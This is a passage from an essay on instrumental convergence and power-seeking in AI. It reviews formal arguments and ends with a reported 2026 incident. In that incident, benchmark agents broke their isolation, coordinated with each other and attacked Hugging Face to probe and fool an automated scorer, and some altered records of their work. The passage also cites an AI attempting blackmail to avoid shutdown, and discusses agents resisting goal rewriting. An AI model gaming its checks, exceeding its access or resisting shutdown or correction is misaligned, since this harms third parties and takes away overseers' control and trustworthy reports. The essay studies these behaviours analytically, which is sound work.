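Now suppose that the agent gives less weight to what comes later. Let γ, a number from 0 to 1, be the weight it puts on the later step. If M is the value of the best room on the right and X is the value of the room on the left, it chooses the right door when γM is greater than X. Because X is uniform, the probability that it falls below any given number between 0 and 1 is that number itself. The average of the highest of three uniform draws is 0.75, so:

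probability of choosing the right door = 0.75 × γ

| Weight on the later step (γ) | Probability of choosing the right door |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.74 |
| 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 |

An observer who knows nothing about the agent's tastes should therefore predict the right door if the agent is patient and the left door if it isn't. If the corridor is k steps long, the weight becomes γ^k. An agent with a γ of 0.99 per year would be more likely to choose the left door if it had to wait 41 years for a choice of rooms. With a wait of 100 years, the probability that it chooses the right door falls to about 27%, and even a million rooms behind that door would raise the probability only to about 37%.

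So to make this prediction, the observer has to know roughly how far ahead the agent cares, which is the length of its light cone in time. An agent that wants something to happen in 2130 for its own sake, and doesn't value it less for being far off, will accept a century of preparation, while an equally skilled agent that cares mainly about this afternoon won't.

Bostrom adds a qualification about agents that discount the future. Such an agent places very little value today on the proceeds of an expedition in the far future, but it also cares very little about the resources needed to launch it. Discounting alone therefore wouldn't set a date after which expansion stopped being worthwhile, but it does discourage projects that use resources long before they produce benefits.

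Alexander Turner and colleagues proved much more general theorems of this kind, which don't depend on uniform draws, in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021). Any four different values can be assigned to the four rooms in 24 ways, and the best room is on the right in 18 of them, so a patient agent prefers the right door in three quarters of the arrangements. Being switched off is rather like taking the left door, because the agent has no further choices afterwards. The theorems therefore suggest that most aims would give a patient agent a reason to avoid being switched off.

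The theorems describe agents that choose perfectly in environments whose structure is known. They don't establish what a trained network will do, and training doesn't produce aims by shuffling values among outcomes.

### Testing the list on random aims

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to test Bostrom's list. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks whether we should expect her to favour some choices over others. If she had n options and no bias, she would choose each with probability 1/n. A means is convergent in Gallow's weak sense if she is more likely than that to choose it, even if the chance is still low.

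He finds that Sia is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that keep her desires as they are, and choices that give her more options later. He finds no bias towards survival, better thinking, new technology or resources.

The bias against chance is the least obvious of these. Suppose Sia can have A for certain, B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D, and that she values each outcome at a random number from 0 to 1. The coin toss is worth the average of two numbers, which is less likely to be extreme than a single number, so it is less likely than A or B to be the best option or the worst. The probability that it is the best is 7/24, or about 29%, compared with about 35% each for A and B.

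The bias towards keeping her desires has a simpler explanation. Suppose Sia will later choose between two outcomes, each with a random value between 0 and 1. If she keeps her desires, she will pick the better one, which is worth 2/3 on average. If someone replaces her desires with unrelated ones, her choice will be worth only 1/2 on average by her present standards. The bias has exceptions, as Bostrom also found. Gallow imagines a Sia who wants only to press a button that changes her desires each time she presses it, so she can't get what she wants without letting them change.

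Gallow also objects to Bostrom's quick step from "this would be valuable to have" to "an agent will probably pursue it". Being a billionaire would help most people with their aims, but few try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. A superintelligence might find wealth much easier to acquire, but Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that Sia would face only small drawbacks is already assuming something about her desires.

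The option that leaves more choices for later is not always the safer one. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette. If she plays and survives, she faces the same choice again. With a limit of ten rounds, there are eleven complete plans, because she can stop before any round or play all ten. Only one of them avoids the gun, so if every plan is equally likely, Sia will probably start by playing.

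Critics object that Gallow's models leave out the actions at issue, such as improving one's technology early to use it later. Gallow answers that his results cover every possible decision. If Sia settles on a complete plan at the start, then for any two plans she is as likely to prefer one as the other. The critics accept this but say it is beside the point, because the best plans for most aims may still begin with the same step.

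An example shows how both can be right. Eight lamps are off, and an agent has three moves. An ordinary move switches on at most one lamp, but the agent can use its first move to fetch a tool that lets it switch on up to four lamps with each of the other two. It wants one particular pattern of lamps, and all 256 patterns are equally likely. The agent can produce all 256 with the tool, but only the 93 with three or fewer lamps on without it. Fetching the tool is therefore a good start whatever the agent wants, and for 64% of aims it is the only start that works. Yet any two complete plans that end in different patterns are equally likely to be the right one, because each is right for one aim in 256.

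The tool works by giving the agent more choices later, which is one of the biases Gallow accepts. The remaining disagreement is whether money, knowledge and machines usually resemble the tool. They often do, and the roulette game seems unusual because its dangerous path is also the one with more decisions. But a means that takes effort and may fail will be worth using for fewer aims than the tool, which takes only one move.

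Another objection applies to every argument that treats aims as randomly drawn. Gallow assumes that knowing how much Sia values one possible world tells us nothing about how much she values any other. But an agent that likes a world with a million oaks will probably also like one with a million and one. More importantly, nobody will choose an agent's aims at random. The aims that matter are the ones training tends to produce, and these may make the items on Bostrom's list more or less attractive than random aims would.

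### What counts as power, and what counts as a reason

In "Will artificial agents pursue power by default?", Christian Tarsney (2025) accepts some truth in the claim that most aims favour power. He doubts that this will often help people predict what an agent will do, because we can't always tell which of two options gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. A fleet of ships gives more power than a seed bank to someone who wants to control trade, but not to someone who wants to restore a forest.

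This difficulty shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power. An agent that could have both the ships and the seed bank wouldn't need to rank them. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-total control. That agrees with Bostrom, whose clearest case is a superintelligence without rivals, but it also makes the prediction least helpful for agents only somewhat more capable than humans.

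Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions an earlier part of the argument. As he reconstructs it, Bostrom reasons as follows:

1. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if, and only if, doing it promotes one of the agent's goals.
2. Acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources would promote almost any goal of a superintelligence.
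3. So almost any superintelligence has a reason to acquire them.

The argument is valid, but its second step depends on what it means to "promote" a goal. Philosophers have defined this either by whether an action raises the probability of success or by how well it fits the goal. Sharadin argues that neither account supports the alarming conclusion, and that accepting either one weakens it.

The probability account raises the question of what to compare an action with. Yudkowsky points out that paying $20,000 for a ticket to San Francisco makes a traveller more likely to get there than doing nothing, but this hardly shows that she will pay it if someone else sells the same ticket for $400. To predict that an agent will gather resources, we have to compare gathering them with the agent's best alternative. Yudkowsky thinks the best plan for an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible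 is very unlikely to leave most of the available matter alone. Comparing options in this way lets us predict what an agent will choose without any theory of reasons, so it avoids Sharadin's objection, but it requires much more information about the agent's options.

Sharadin also notes that philosophers have used convergence to reach much happier conclusions. Immanuel Kant argued that everyone has a reason to want people to help one another, because everyone will sometimes need help, whatever their plans. John Rawls based his theory of justice partly on "primary goods" that people would want whatever they thought made a good life. Kant's argument relies on humans needing each other, so it might not apply to a mind that could manage alone.

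Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler (2025) argue in "A timing problem for instrumental convergence" that rational agents have no general reason to preserve their goals. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. Suppose a woman trains for a marathon until she gives up the goal, and then has no reason to train. She never failed to take the means to a goal she had at the time, so she hasn't been irrational in this sense.

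This seems right about someone who simply stops wanting something, but it is less convincing about an agent that has to decide in advance whether to let its goals change. When engineers offer to rewrite Feller, it still wants timber in 2130, and refusing is a means to getting it, so Feller would neglect its present goal if it agreed. The timing problem does show that an agent's goals might drift without any failure of rationality if the change never came up as a decision. An observer who counted on a rational agent to keep its goals for a century would therefore need some evidence that it guarded against drift.

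### The attack on Hugging Face

The behavior of AI agents now provides some evidence about which means they seek. In the shutdown experiment, Sonnet 4.5 sometimes attempted blackmail in what looks like a means of survival, but that was a single invented scenario. A much larger case occurred in July 2026, without anyone having set out to test for convergence.

OpenAI was running its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and intended to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and got into its internal systems. About 95% of the agents involved were copies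 of an unreleased research model, and most of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

Because of a flaw in the benchmark, many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the secret codes that were supposed to prove success. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any code they had obtained improperly, so they tried to find out how the scorer worked in order to fool it. According to METR, the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly a search for clues about the scorer rather than an attempt to steal answers. OpenAI hadn't set up the check the agents expected, so they could have passed by submitting the codes they already had.

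Much of this fits Bostrom's list. The agents sought information, better tools, and access to computers outside their own. Some also tried to alter the records of what they had done. Nobody had told them to pursue these things, which were useful to them only as means. But convergence means that agents with different aims seek the same means, and nearly all of these agents wanted a passing score from the same scorer. That shared aim is enough to explain why they sought the same means, so the incident is weak evidence that agents with other aims would seek them too.

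The agents' attitude to their own survival is harder to reconcile with the prediction. Some ran experiments that risked crashing their own systems or failing their own tasks, to learn something useful to the others. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers that had little of their working budget left, and sometimes pressured them. One agent, considering a step that could help only the others, after its own run had ended, reasoned that it "would be altruistic". Another abandoned a similar experiment because it judged the risk to its own task too high.

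Bostrom's remark about copies may explain part of this. If the agents cared about the group's success, they could reasonably accept losing one member. The agent that started the main message board handed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, so the work could continue without it. But there are other explanations. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, and they may have taken requests from other agents as instructions. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, as posted on LessWrong, also describes an agent that called the activity malicious and refused to take part.

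A narrower account therefore predicts more of the details. On this account, the agents had learned to pursue a high score and to cooperate with other agents, and they took whatever access seemed likely to help with that. This would explain why they looked for information about the scorer in particular, and why one of the leading coordinators seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when its helpers found no connection to their tasks. An agent that wanted power for any future use would have had a reason to keep what it had gained.

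But the evidence for that loss of interest is weak. The coordinator's record ends shortly afterwards, so it may simply have run out of budget. A large share of the agents also stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside cut them off, and nobody can know what they would have done with their access. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long records to read. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and they warn that its summaries may have been too charitable. The inquiry did not cover how the agents acquired these tendencies in training.

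The two accounts are also compatible, since convergence is about means and the narrower account supplies the aim. Someone who knew in June that the agents wanted to satisfy a scorer could have used convergence to predict that they would seek more information and access than they were given. It would have been much harder to predict that this would lead them to Hugging Face. One investigator titled a personal essay on the incident *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

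As far as METR could infer the agents' aim, they would have achieved it or failed within days, so computers and passwords that became useful only the following year would have been worth nothing to them. An agent that wanted something in 2130 would have had many more uses for the same access and a much stronger reason to keep it.
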